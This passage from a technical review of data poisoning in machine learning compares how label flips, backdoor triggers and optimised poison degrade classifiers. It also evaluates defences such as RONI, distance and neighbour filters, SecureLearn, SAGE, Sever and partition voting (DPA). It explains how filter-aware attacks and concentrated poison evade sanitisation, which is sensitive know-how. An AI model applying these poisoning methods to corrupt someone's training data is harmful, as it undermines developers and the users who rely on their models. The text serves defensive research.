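| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 | 3.30 |
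| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The forest lost less accuracy than either linear model, the SVM or logistic regression, in all six label-flip comparisons. The SVM lost less than logistic regression on MNIST at flip rates of 10% and 20%, but more on Fashion-MNIST at every rate.

Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so they chose the images and the wrong labels only once. The forest made 11, 7 and 15 extra errors on MNIST, and the SVM did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of the labels flipped than with 10%. Differences this small could easily disappear or reverse with another seed.

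The backdoor made the models give the attacker's chosen answer for 97% to 100% of the test images with the white square, while accuracy on clean images usually fell by about one percentage point or less. The forest was the most accurate model on clean data and the least affected by label flips, but the backdoor worked on it almost every time.

### When random forests do worst

Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, found nearly the opposite order. They trained ten models to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families and randomly flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until they flipped more than 60% of the labels. A multilayer perceptron, a neural network with at least one hidden layer, did slightly better. The random forest's accuracy fell almost in a straight line from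 the start, and they rated it the least robust model.

Having seven classes helps explain how any model could stay accurate with so many wrong labels. As with the flipped digits, the correct label can still be the most common one. If 60% of a family's labels are wrong but spread evenly over the other six classes, the correct label covers 40% of the samples and each wrong label only 10%. The number of classes doesn't explain why the forest did so badly, since it did well on ten classes of images with about as much data.

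Gaussian Naive Bayes was inaccurate even before the attack, so little can be learned from its results about how well it resists poisoning. Bhargava and Stamp think it was inaccurate because the features depended on one another. A convolutional network lost accuracy about as quickly as the forest, but it learned from the malware's instructions arranged as an image, while the multilayer perceptron learned from weighted instruction frequencies. The choice of features may have mattered as much as the choice of network.

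Older research on random labelling errors is just as divided. In *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016), decision trees and random forests kept 99% accuracy on two datasets with 40% of the labels wrong, while the SVM fell to about 90% on one and 80% on the other. *On the intrinsic robustness to noise of some leading classifiers* (2020) disputes the claim that forests are robust and describes SVMs and logistic regression as more trustworthy when labels may be wrong. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) cites an earlier comparison in which Naive Bayes tolerated noise best.

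The order can also change when the attacker chooses which labels to flip. Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, flipped the labels of the samples furthest from the decision boundary. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, flipping 15% of the labels lowered Gaussian Naive Bayes's accuracy by 56%. The decision tree, which random flips had affected most in the team's other study, lost the least accuracy, 12%, followed by the forest at 18%. Iris has only 150 flowers, so the difference between the tree and the forest is at most eight flowers. The attack also found the furthest samples with a separate substitute model for each algorithm, so the models may not all have learned from the same wrong labels.

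### Why the models react differently

Naive Bayes adds up counts, so random label flips mix the two classes' word frequencies without reversing them. The rare word from the SpamBayes example appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and 2 of 5,000 spam emails. Flipping 10% of the labels in each class leaves about 18.2 legitimate and 3.8 spam emails with the word. Its spam score rises from 0.09 to 0.17, so the word still counts as evidence of legitimate mail. The dictionary attack could raise the score to 0.83 with 101 emails because it added the word to spam without adding it to legitimate mail.

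Gaussian Naive Bayes behaves similarly when the errors are random and balanced. In the malware example, with class averages of 0 and 4, flipping 10% of the labels in each class moves the averages to 0.4 and 3.6 and widens both bell curves equally, so the boundary stays at 2. Flipping the labels of the most extreme samples distorts the variance more than random flips do, which is consistent with the large loss on Iris.

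Class balance also matters for linear discriminant analysis, a related method that fits bell curves to the classes but assumes they have the same shape. In a simulation in *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018), random label errors reduced this method's accuracy however much training data it had, while an SVM and k-nearest neighbours recovered as the training set grew. The size of the lasting loss depends on the error rate, how common each class is and how far apart the classes are.

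In an SVM, a sample with a flipped label usually becomes a support vector. A linear SVM can't bend its boundary around that sample, so the whole boundary may shift. When labels are flipped at random, these shifts largely cancel out.

A large neural network or a forest can learn an odd sample separately and leave most other answers unchanged. This can still cause errors, because a decision tree that isolates a mislabelled sample will give the same wrong label to new samples that end up beside it. In a forest, the other trees can outvote these local mistakes, which would explain why the forest did so much better than the single tree in Birmingham. K-nearest neighbours benefits in the same way from consulting more neighbours. Its accuracy with 25% of BotDroid's labels flipped was 69% with three neighbours and 89% with fifteen.

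### Using poison made for another model

The same differences affect whether poison made for one model works on another. Suppose a victim's model has a loss of L on clean validation samples. If the attacker changes the features of a poisoned sample by a small amount δ, the loss after retraining is roughly

L + δ · ∇L,

where ∇L is the direction that raises the victim's loss fastest. An attacker without access to the victim's model has to calculate δ from a substitute. The poison therefore works best when the gradients of the two models point in nearly the same direction, as Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, confirmed in their tests.

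Muñoz-González and colleagues made poison for two linear classifiers, logistic regression and Adaline (which minimises squared error), and for a network with ten hidden neurons, then tried each batch on the other two models. They used 100 training samples of either email or software, some of it ransomware. Poison made for one linear classifier harmed the other about as much as its target. It harmed the network less, though still noticeably, and poison made for the network had much less effect on the linear classifiers. When they attacked each model directly, the network had a small advantage on the email data but none on the ransomware data.

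In their small test on digits, poison made for logistic regression had no effect on a convolutional network, which is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that Lu and colleagues later measured. The two teams' results conflict on whether poison made for a neural network works against logistic regression, so the evidence against using linear models as substitutes is stronger than the evidence against using deep ones.

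Demontis and colleagues tested more combinations. They trained models to tell 8s from 9s using 500 images and added up to 125 poisoned ones (25 per 100 clean images). Their substitutes were SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, which are also linear. They trained each type with both strong and weak regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple. The victims also included random forests and neural networks.

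The most effective substitute was usually regularised about as strongly as the victim. Poison made on a substitute sometimes did more harm than poison made on the victim itself, probably because the search on a smoother substitute avoided poor local maxima. The random forests resisted the attack well, as did the neural networks when the poison came from strongly regularised linear models. Demontis and colleagues suggest that these victims had enough capacity to fit the poisoned digits separately.

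However, they never made poison specifically for the forests or the networks. Their gradient method doesn't work on forests, and they considered an efficient attack on neural networks an open problem. Their results therefore show only that these models resist poison made for other models. Later attacks designed for neural networks did much more damage, and a forest might also do worse against an attack designed for it.

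### Obstacles to a general ranking

Even within one experiment, ranking the models by accuracy lost can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy after the attack. With 20% of the MNIST labels flipped, the linear SVM lost two percentage points less than logistic regression but was still less accurate, at 79.05% against 83.00%. A developer who expected poisoning would therefore do better to choose logistic regression.

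In tests by Demontis and colleagues, weakly regularised models were easier to poison than strongly regularised models of the same type. For a linear SVM, they compared C = 100 (weak regularisation) with C = 0.01 (strong). A larger C lets each poisoned sample shift the boundary more. An SVM could therefore look more or less robust than a neural network depending on how the researchers tuned the two. Stronger regularisation can also lower accuracy on clean data.

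The experiments that control best for chance, by Muñoz-González et al. and Demontis et al., average their main comparisons over ten random splits but use only 100 to 500 training samples. Optimised poison tends to do more harm on small training sets.

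## Finding and removing poisoned samples

None of the model families stays accurate under every attack, so developers often try to remove poisoned samples before training, which is called data sanitisation. A filter scores every training sample and discards the most suspicious-looking ones. This is difficult because the developer usually has to learn what looks suspicious from the same data that the attacker has poisoned.

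### Four kinds of filter

RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, trains a model with and without a sample and rejects the sample if it makes the model less accurate. The method relies on each poisoned sample noticeably lowering accuracy by itself.

A distance filter calculates the centre of each class by averaging its samples, then removes samples that are too far from the centre of their labelled class. It relies on harmful samples being far from that centre and on the calculated centre being roughly right.

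A neighbour filter compares each training sample with the k samples most similar to it and removes the sample if most of those k have a different label. Another version ignores labels and removes samples that are far from their neighbours. Both versions rely on poisoned samples being isolated from one another.

A loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the samples that the model fits worst. This works only if the model has learned mainly from the clean samples.

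The small SVM example shows how these assumptions can fail. Its four clean points are negative at −2 and −1 and positive at 1 and 2. Adding a poisoned point at 5 with a negative label makes the SVM classify everything as negative. The table shows the result of using each filter to find the most suspicious point, first with one poisoned point at 5 and then with two.

| Filter | One poisoned point | Two poisoned points |
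|---|---|---|
| RONI | Catches it: accuracy rises from 50% to 100% without it | Misses both: removing either one leaves accuracy at 50% |
| Distance from class centre | Catches it: it is 4.3 from the centre, and the furthest clean point is 2.7 away | Misses both: they are 3.25 from the centre, but the clean point at −2 is 3.75 away |
| Label of nearest neighbour | Catches it: its neighbour, at 2, is positive | Misses both: each is the other's nearest neighbour |
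| Training loss | Misses it: its loss is 0, but the loss on each positive point is 2 | Misses both, for the same reason |

Two poisoned points for four clean ones is far more poison than most attackers could add, but the defences have the same weaknesses on larger datasets. Only the distance filter has a simple remedy. If the developer knew the true centre of the negative class, −1.5, the filter could measure distances from there. Both poisoned points are 6.5 away from it, and the clean negative points are only 0.5 away.

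### RONI and the spam attacks

Nelson and colleagues designed RONI to protect SpamBayes. To check an email, they drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the available mail. They trained SpamBayes on the 20, trained it again on those 20 plus the email being checked, and compared how many mistakes the two versions made on the validation emails. They did this with five random draws and averaged the results.

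They tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, repeating each version 15 times. It caught every attack email and rejected none of the ordinary ones. On average, each attack email made SpamBayes misclassify at least 6.8 more of the roughly 25 legitimate validation emails, and no ordinary spam email caused more than 4.4 additional errors of this kind.

The training sets' tiny size matters because one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000, and because attack emails rarely mask each other as the two points at 5 do. If 1% of the available mail is poison, about 82% of random sets of 20 emails contain none, but this falls to 12% if 10% of the mail is poison.

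Nelson and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. All 120 harmless emails were spam, so the experiments didn't measure how often RONI would reject legitimate mail. They also didn't include an attacker who knew about RONI. Such an attacker could spread the dictionary over many shorter emails, each of which would probably do too little harm for RONI to detect.

RONI failed against a targeted version of the attack, in which the attacker sends emails containing the words of one message that the filter should block, such as a competitor's bid. The harm appears only when that message arrives, so the validation emails don't reveal it.

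Most of RONI's computation is repeated training. Each email needs up to ten training runs, so checking 10,000 emails can take 100,000 runs. This is practical for SpamBayes because each run only counts the words in about 20 emails. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, RONI could take 500,000 runs, or almost a year at one minute each. A neural network also learns very little from 20 images. With a much larger training set, the effect of one image would probably be smaller than the random differences between runs.

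### A limit on what can pass a fixed filter

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, addressed this by calculating an upper bound on the damage that any added poison can do after passing a given filter. Their bound on the average test loss is

minimum over θ of [clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ on any sample the filter accepts)],

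where θ is a classifier's weights and ε is the poisoning rate. As with the limit from Suya and colleagues, the argument is that training can't end with a higher total loss than another classifier would have on the same data. Suya and colleagues make the comparison only with the clean classifier. Trying other classifiers can give a lower and therefore more useful bound. Steinhardt and colleagues also assume enough training data for the test loss to be close to the loss on the clean training samples.

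Suppose the clean samples are at −2 and 2, and the filter accepts any sample within 1 of the centre of its class. All accepted positive samples are then between 1 and 3. A classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 has no hinge loss on any clean or accepted sample, so the bound is zero and poison cannot do any harm.

If the filter accepts samples up to a distance of 3, the attacker can put a positive sample at −1. The best choice for the bound is now w = 0.5, which has no loss on the clean samples and a loss of 1.5 on the poisoned one. The bound is 1.5ε, or 0.045 at a poisoning rate of 3%. Every error has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can't exceed 4.5%. At a poisoning rate of 30%, the limit is 45%.

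To calculate the bound on real data, Steinhardt and colleagues alternate between finding the accepted sample with the highest loss and adjusting the classifier to reduce that loss. The samples they find also form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound can't be much higher than the worst damage an attack could do.

"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested a combination of two distance filters on linear SVMs. One measures distance from the class centre in every direction. The other, called the slab, measures it only along the line through the two class centres. In the first tests, the developer was assumed to know the true centres. On MNIST 1s and 7s with 30% poison, the upper bound on the error rate was 7%, and no attack tested raised the error above 4%. On the Dogfish pictures, the bound was 10% and the highest error was again 4%.

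Even a filter that uses the true centre of each class can fail on other datasets. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews that the classifier labels as positive or negative, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful sample that stays within the permitted distance of the centre.

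The bound covers an attacker who knows the filter, the clean data and the training method, which makes it a much harder test than trying a list of older attacks. But it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter doesn't discard clean samples that matter. The second assumption is doubtful for a very strict filter, and Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of a threshold that removes 30% of the data.

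Calculating the bound also requires the clean data. A developer can therefore use it to compare filters on well-known datasets, but not to certify a model whose training data may already contain poison. The bound doesn't apply to neural networks, because their training loss isn't convex.

### When poison moves the filter

Developers rarely know the true class centres, so they usually have to estimate them from the training data. An attacker can then move the centres as well as the decision boundary. The table shows the results when Steinhardt and colleagues fitted the same two filters to the poisoned data, at a poisoning rate of 30%.

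| Dataset | Clean error | Bound with true centres | Highest error with true centres | Error with centres fitted to poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1% | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 10% | 4% | 22% |

The 7% bound applies only to a filter that the attacker can't influence, so the 40% error rate doesn't contradict it. The bound therefore gives no guarantee to a developer who fits the filter to whatever data arrives.

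Suppose the attacker puts all the poison at one point in one of two equally large classes. At a poisoning rate of 30%, that class has 60 poisoned samples for every 100 clean ones, so its centre moves 37.5% (60/160) of the way to the poison. A poisoned sample can then be 1.6 times as far from the true centre as it could if the centre had not moved, and still pass a distance filter with the same threshold. At a poisoning rate of 3%, it can be only 1.06 times as far.

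The slab is easier to manipulate because moving one class centre also rotates the line between the two centres. In the MNIST attack, this rotation let the attacker place samples far beyond the centre of the opposite class. The other distance filter was too loose to stop them.

The centres move less when there is less poison. With 5% poison or less, the worst-case training loss on MNIST was 0.12 even with the fitted filter, which means an error rate of at most about 12%. A fitted filter may therefore still be useful on well-separated data if the developer has good reason to think the attacker controls only a few per cent of the samples.

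### Attacks that treat filters as constraints

The same three researchers later showed that 3% poison is enough on data whose classes are less well separated. In their tests, the developer fitted a filter to the mix of clean and poisoned data and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The researchers tried the two distance filters, a loss filter, a neighbour filter and one that removes samples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data.

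Older attacks search for the most harmful samples without accounting for the filters, and the filters stopped them in these tests. The new attacks add the filters to the two-level problem as constraints, so the attacker still maximises the test loss, but only over samples that the filters would accept.

For a distance filter, this constraint just limits where a sample can be. A loss filter is harder to include because a sample's loss depends on the model that training will produce. The attacker therefore chooses target parameters first, as in gradient cancelling, then considers only samples with a low loss under them. If the attack succeeds, the trained model is close to the target, so the poison also has a low loss under the trained model and the loss filter removes little of it.

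An attacker who concentrates the poison in a few places needs no separate constraint to pass the neighbour filter, because each poisoned sample then has others close by, as the two points at 5 do. Concentration also makes the model more likely to fit the poison, which helps the poison pass the loss filter. It need not weaken the attack. For a two-class SVM and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, the researchers proved that poison at one location per class can do as much damage as any larger collection of poisoned samples.

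With 3% poison, their attacks raised a linear SVM's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. The researchers tested the five filters one at a time, and the attacks got past all of them. On all ten MNIST digits, the error rate reached 15.2% with a distance filter and 13.7% with a loss filter. The attacks did less damage on Dogfish and on MNIST 1s and 7s, as the 2017 bound would suggest.

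These attackers knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. When they didn't know the test set, the error rates from three versions of the attack on Enron fell from 18–24% to 11–19%. The loss filter also became much more effective when the developer used a different loss function or training algorithm from the one the attacker expected. Keeping these details secret may therefore help, unless an insider reveals them.

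Stronger regularisation generally made the attacks more harmful when the developer used a distance filter, because the SVM was less able to fit the clean and poisoned samples at the same time. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used no filters and trained on only 500 images.

The poisoned samples passed automatic checks, but the researchers didn't try to make the labels look right to a person, so someone who inspected the samples might notice many of the poisoned ones.

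### Filters for particular kinds of poison

Later work on label flips also suggests that coordinated poison is harder to find. In *The robustness of popular multiclass machine learning models*, an anomaly filter detected an average of 63% of random flips but only 25% of flips the attacker chose by clustering the data.

Some researchers design filters for a single attack. *Defending against beta poisoning attacks in machine learning models* (Gürsoy, 2025) proposes four defences against Beta Poisoning, an attack that lowers accuracy by making the classes impossible to separate with a straight boundary. Two compare samples with their neighbours, and another uses clustering. A defence that depends on the features of one attack may not work on poison made in another way.

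Coordinated attacks create clusters of poisoned samples. *BIC-Based Mixture Model Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* describes a filter that divides the training data into groups and removes those that appear to contain poison. It resembles the spam defence from Miller and colleagues but works with several kinds of classifier. Poison that is concentrated to pass a neighbour filter might be easier for this method to find, although an attacker who knew about both filters could look for a compromise that passes them.

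Other methods tolerate some poison during training instead of trying to remove it all beforehand. Sever repeatedly removes samples with unusual gradients, while partition voting trains separate classifiers on non-overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

### SecureLearn

SecureLearn combines a neighbour filter with an outlier filter. Paracha (2025), in *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Birmingham City University, presents it as a defence for both neural networks and older kinds of model. It has three steps:

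1. Find each sample's seven nearest neighbours. If at least 40% of them share the most common label, give the sample that label.
2. Remove samples that are more than three standard deviations from the average of the dataset.
3. Add slightly altered copies of samples near the decision boundary and train on the enlarged set.

Paracha tested SecureLearn on Gaussian Naive Bayes, a multilayer perceptron, decision trees and random forests. The training data came from Iris and from two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. The attacks were random label changes, a subpopulation attack and Paracha's own attack on outliers.

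The neural networks did best, with a recall of at least 97% against every attack. Recall is the share of a class's samples that the model finds. Random forests kept a recall of at least 84% when the outlier attack poisoned 20% of the data. Gaussian Naive Bayes had a recall as low as 57% on MNIST, but it often does poorly on that dataset even without poison, so the attack may not be the main cause of the low recall.

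The thesis also gives an accuracy above 90% for every model, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 57%. MNIST has about the same number of images of each digit, so average recall and accuracy should be nearly equal. Paracha may have calculated accuracy separately for each digit, as the share of images that the model correctly classifies as being that digit or not. A model that gets 57% of images right would then average about 91%.

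SecureLearn was tested against three attacks, which are too few to support Paracha's claim that it is the first defence that works against all types of data poisoning. The attacks were also general ones, not tailored to SecureLearn's rules, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows those rules.

Such an attacker might target the malware detector from the section on Naive Bayes, whose single feature averages 0 in harmless files and 4 in malicious ones. Suppose the training set has 1,000 files of each kind, and the attacker adds 30 malicious files with a value of −16. All seven nearest neighbours of each poisoned file are also poisoned, so the first step does not change their labels. The second step removes them because they are 5.7 standard deviations below the average.

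An attacker who knew about the second step could use −5 instead, which is just within three standard deviations. The poisoned files would then pass both filters, and a Gaussian Naive Bayes detector would flag about 5% of harmless files instead of 2.3%. The outlier filter limits how extreme the poison can be, but most of the increase in false positives remains.

### SAGE and verified samples

A developer can avoid fitting a filter to poisoned data by starting from a trusted set. Many methods need 100 to 1,000 verified clean images, and one uses 10,000. *SAGE* describes a method of the same name that needs only 20 clean images for CIFAR-10, two from each class, but it also needs two images that an expert has confirmed as poisoned.

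SAGE starts with a network that has learned from a separate dataset to give similar features to images of the same class. It uses those features to compare every other training image with the 22 verified ones. If sⱼ is the similarity to verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, the estimated probability of poison is

p = Σ gⱼ exp(τsⱼ) / Σ exp(τsⱼ).

The number τ controls how much more heavily the most similar images are weighted than the rest. SAGE removes any image for which p is at least 0.5.

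In tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 training images to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

The clean examples need to cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

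These results may not hold for poison meant to lower accuracy. The researchers tested only targeted attacks and backdoors, where all the poison serves one purpose and, in these tests, comes from one class, so two poisoned samples may represent the rest well. Gradient cancelling starts from randomly chosen training images, so its poison can come from every class. SAGE also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points compared with no defence. That loss may be acceptable for stopping a backdoor, but at its largest it is close to the 5.5 points by which TGDA lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy.

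The researchers didn't test an attacker who knew about SAGE. They suggest that such an attacker could make poisoned images less similar to one another, so that a few verified examples would no longer represent the rest. They argue that the attacker wouldn't know which images the developer would verify, but an attacker who varied all the poisoned images wouldn't need to know.

They also assume that the verified labels are correct. In earlier research they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images whose features the attacker had altered but whose labels still looked right. A single poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made another detector perform worse than random selection. SAGE's smaller set is easier to check carefully, but the researchers didn't test what happens when it contains a mistake.

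Finding the two poisoned examples could take much more work than verifying 22 images. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, an expert who makes no mistakes would have to check about 200 random images to find two. An expert who missed 86% of poisoned images would have to check more than 1,400.

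## Training methods that tolerate poisoned samples

A developer who can't find every poisoned sample can still limit how much the poison affects the model. Some training methods drop suspicious samples during training. Others restrict the influence of each sample, which sometimes lets the developer prove how much poison the model can withstand. So far, the proofs cover either very small amounts of poison or very small models.

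### Trimmed loss

Trimmed-loss training assumes that at most m of the n training samples are bad, and fits the model only to the n − m samples with the lowest losses. In symbols, it solves

minimise over θ and S: Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summed over a set S of n − m samples.

There are too many possible sets of n − m samples to try them all. The usual shortcut is to train on the current set, replace it with the n − m samples that now have the lowest losses, and repeat until the set stops changing. A sample dropped in one round can return in the next, whereas a filter applied before training removes samples permanently.

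This shortcut can fail even when solving the formula exactly would give the right answer. Suppose the developer may drop one point in the small SVM example with one poisoned point at 5. With C = 1, the SVM's objective is 0.5 after dropping the poisoned point and 2 after dropping a positive point. But the first round trains on all five points, so the poisoned point has no loss, as with the loss filter, and the method therefore drops a positive point. Retraining gives the same SVM, which classifies everything as negative, so the search stops.

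*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) confirmed this weakness experimentally. Poisoned samples that resemble one another often have lower losses than the clean data once the model has trained on both.

### Choosing samples when labels may be wrong

Trimming also removes correctly labelled samples that are hard to classify, such as a blurred photo of a stop sign. According to *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026), keeping only the samples with the smallest losses gives the cleanest training set but also the least informative one.

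Many methods for speeding up training favour samples with large losses or gradients, because the model seems to have the most to learn from them. This works badly when labels are wrong. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped at random, a network trained on the quarter of the images with the largest errors early in training reached 27.5% accuracy, compared with 81.8% for one trained on a random quarter.

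Horváth and colleagues instead train three networks briefly and rank all samples by their loss in each, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled sample tends to be among the hardest for every network. The rank of a correctly labelled sample near the decision boundary varies more, because the boundary differs slightly between networks. The made-up ranks below show how two scores use this difference.

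| Sample | Ranks in three networks | Variance of the ranks | Mean rank × (1 − mean rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Near the boundary | 0.40, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.23 |
| Easy | 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The sample near the boundary ranks higher on both scores. When Horváth and colleagues used the score in the last column to choose a quarter of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, accuracy was 3.8 to 11.3 points higher than with a random quarter in every test with wrong labels. They also used the variance to decide how often to train on each sample, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 points when labels were wrong but lowered it by 1.2 points when they were all correct. The three extra networks added 2% to 4% to the computation needed for training.

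The method depends on wrong labels usually having higher losses than correct ones. That was true of random flips and of mistakes by human annotators, but an attacker can look for wrong labels with low losses. ALFA, for example, chooses flips that a retrained SVM can fit easily. Poisoned samples with altered features and plausible labels may not have high losses either.

### Sever

Sever looks at gradients instead of losses. To shift the trained weights, a small number of poisoned samples need large gradients that point in roughly the same direction. Sever finds them as follows:

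1. Train a model on the current samples.
2. Calculate each sample's gradient at the trained weights, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which these gradients vary most.
4. Give each sample the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ)·v)², where gᵢ is its gradient and ḡ is the average.
5. Choose a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove the samples above it, and repeat from step 1. Stop when the scores add up to less than a set limit.

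Suppose the gradients of 100 clean samples have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their average along one direction is −0.3. Three poisoned samples can cancel that average if each has a gradient of 10 along that direction. Each scores about 100, against roughly 1 for a typical clean sample, so they are easy to find. But if the attacker can add 100 samples, each needs a gradient of only 0.3, well within the normal variation.

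Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that Sever's error doesn't grow with the number of weights, provided the clean gradients don't vary too much. For a convex loss, Sever produces a model close to the best possible one. For a neural network, they can guarantee only that the clean data's average gradient will be small at the final weights. Training could stop at such a point even if the network is inaccurate.

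Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron emails against attacks designed to get past common filters. With 1% of the training samples poisoned, the error rate was 7.4% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with simpler defences, compared with 3% without poison. Sever therefore kept the increase in error to less than half of what the best simpler defence allowed, but the error rate still more than doubled.

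### Sever against gradient cancelling

Sever should work well against gradient cancelling, because the attack relies on giving a few samples very large gradients. Lu and colleagues tested Sever against the attack on MNIST. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. "Clipped" means that the attacker kept pixel values within the range of the real images.

| Model | Poisoned images per 100 clean | No defence | Sever | Clipped, no defence | Clipped, Sever |
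|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3 | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 3 | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 3 | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10 | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At a poisoning rate of 3%, Sever cut the convolutional network's loss of accuracy from 9.55 points to 5.55. It prevented a much smaller share of the damage at higher rates, as the example with 100 poisoned samples would suggest. At the 3% rate, a simple range check prevented nearly as much of the loss as Sever did, because it forced the attacker to use clipped images. Using both reduced the loss to 4.36 points, still almost four times the loss TGDA caused with no defence.

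These results may overstate how well Sever works, because Lu and colleagues had it remove exactly as many images as they had added, a number a developer wouldn't know. They also tried two other defences on the convolutional network at the same rate. Removing the images estimated to have the most influence on the model recovered 0.98 points. MaxUp, which trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image, recovered only 0.16.

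### Bagging and partition voting

Bagging trains many models on random samples of the training data and takes a vote. A poisoned sample affects only the models that receive it, and the others can outvote them. Researchers proposed this as a defence against poisoning in 2011, but it is hard to say exactly how many votes one sample can change. Suppose each of 1,200 models learns from 50 random images out of 60,000. An image reaches one model on average, but about 8% of the images reach three or more. Guarantees for bagging are therefore probabilistic, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains.

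*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) removed chance by putting every sample in exactly one part of the data. DPA adds up an image's pixel values, divides the total by the number of parts, and uses the remainder to choose the part. The choice depends only on that image, so an attacker can't move a clean image to another part by adding or removing other images. DPA then trains one model on each part, with a fixed random seed and the samples in a fixed order, so the same part always produces the same model.

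Suppose 1,200 models vote on a photograph, with 800 for "stop" and 400 for "speed limit". Each inserted sample enters only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote. A vote that switches from "stop" to "speed limit" narrows the gap of 400 by two, so 200 insertions could tie the vote at 600 each. DPA breaks ties in favor of the class with the lower class number, so the attacker needs at least 200 or 201 insertions, depending on how the classes are numbered. Deleting a sample also changes at most one vote. Replacing a sample counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts, so about 100 replacements could be enough.

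In general, if n₁ models vote for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the prediction is safe from

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, or from ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1)/2⌋ if the runner-up would win a tie. The brackets mean rounding down. This holds for any kind of poison, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Unlike the 2017 damage bound, this result doesn't require the developer to have clean training data. If the models trained on possibly poisoned data vote 800 to 400, removing up to 199 inserted samples could not change the winner, so training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

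### The price of voting

Each model trains on a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes. With 1,200 models on MNIST, each trains on about 50 images. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, including those for a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. "Poison covered" is the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still guaranteed to be correct for half of the test images.

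| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Poison covered | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 | 0.01% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 | 0.05% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 35.64% | 4 | 0.01% |

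Using more models can allow a larger winning margin, but each model learns from fewer samples. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the smaller training sets had the stronger effect. Even when they all agree, 1,200 models can't guarantee a prediction against more than 600 insertions, which is 1% of MNIST. None of these results comes close to the 3% rate used in most of the attack experiments.

Lu and colleagues tested DPA with 1,200 models against gradient cancelling at a poisoning rate of 0.8%. DPA lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy from 99.13% to 95.53%, and to 93.15% with 3,000 models. The table compares accuracy with and without DPA, calculated from their reported losses.

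| Model | Clean, no DPA | Poisoned, no DPA | Clean, DPA | Poisoned, DPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 84.10% | 91.33% | 86.65% |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | 95.79% | 94.65% | 93.36% |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 96.36% | 95.53% | 93.87% |

DPA reduced the damage from the poison in every case, but it lowered the accuracy of both neural networks more than the attack did. A developer worried only about this attack at this rate would do better without DPA. However, DPA provides a guarantee against stronger attacks, which here covered 47% of the convolutional network's test predictions.

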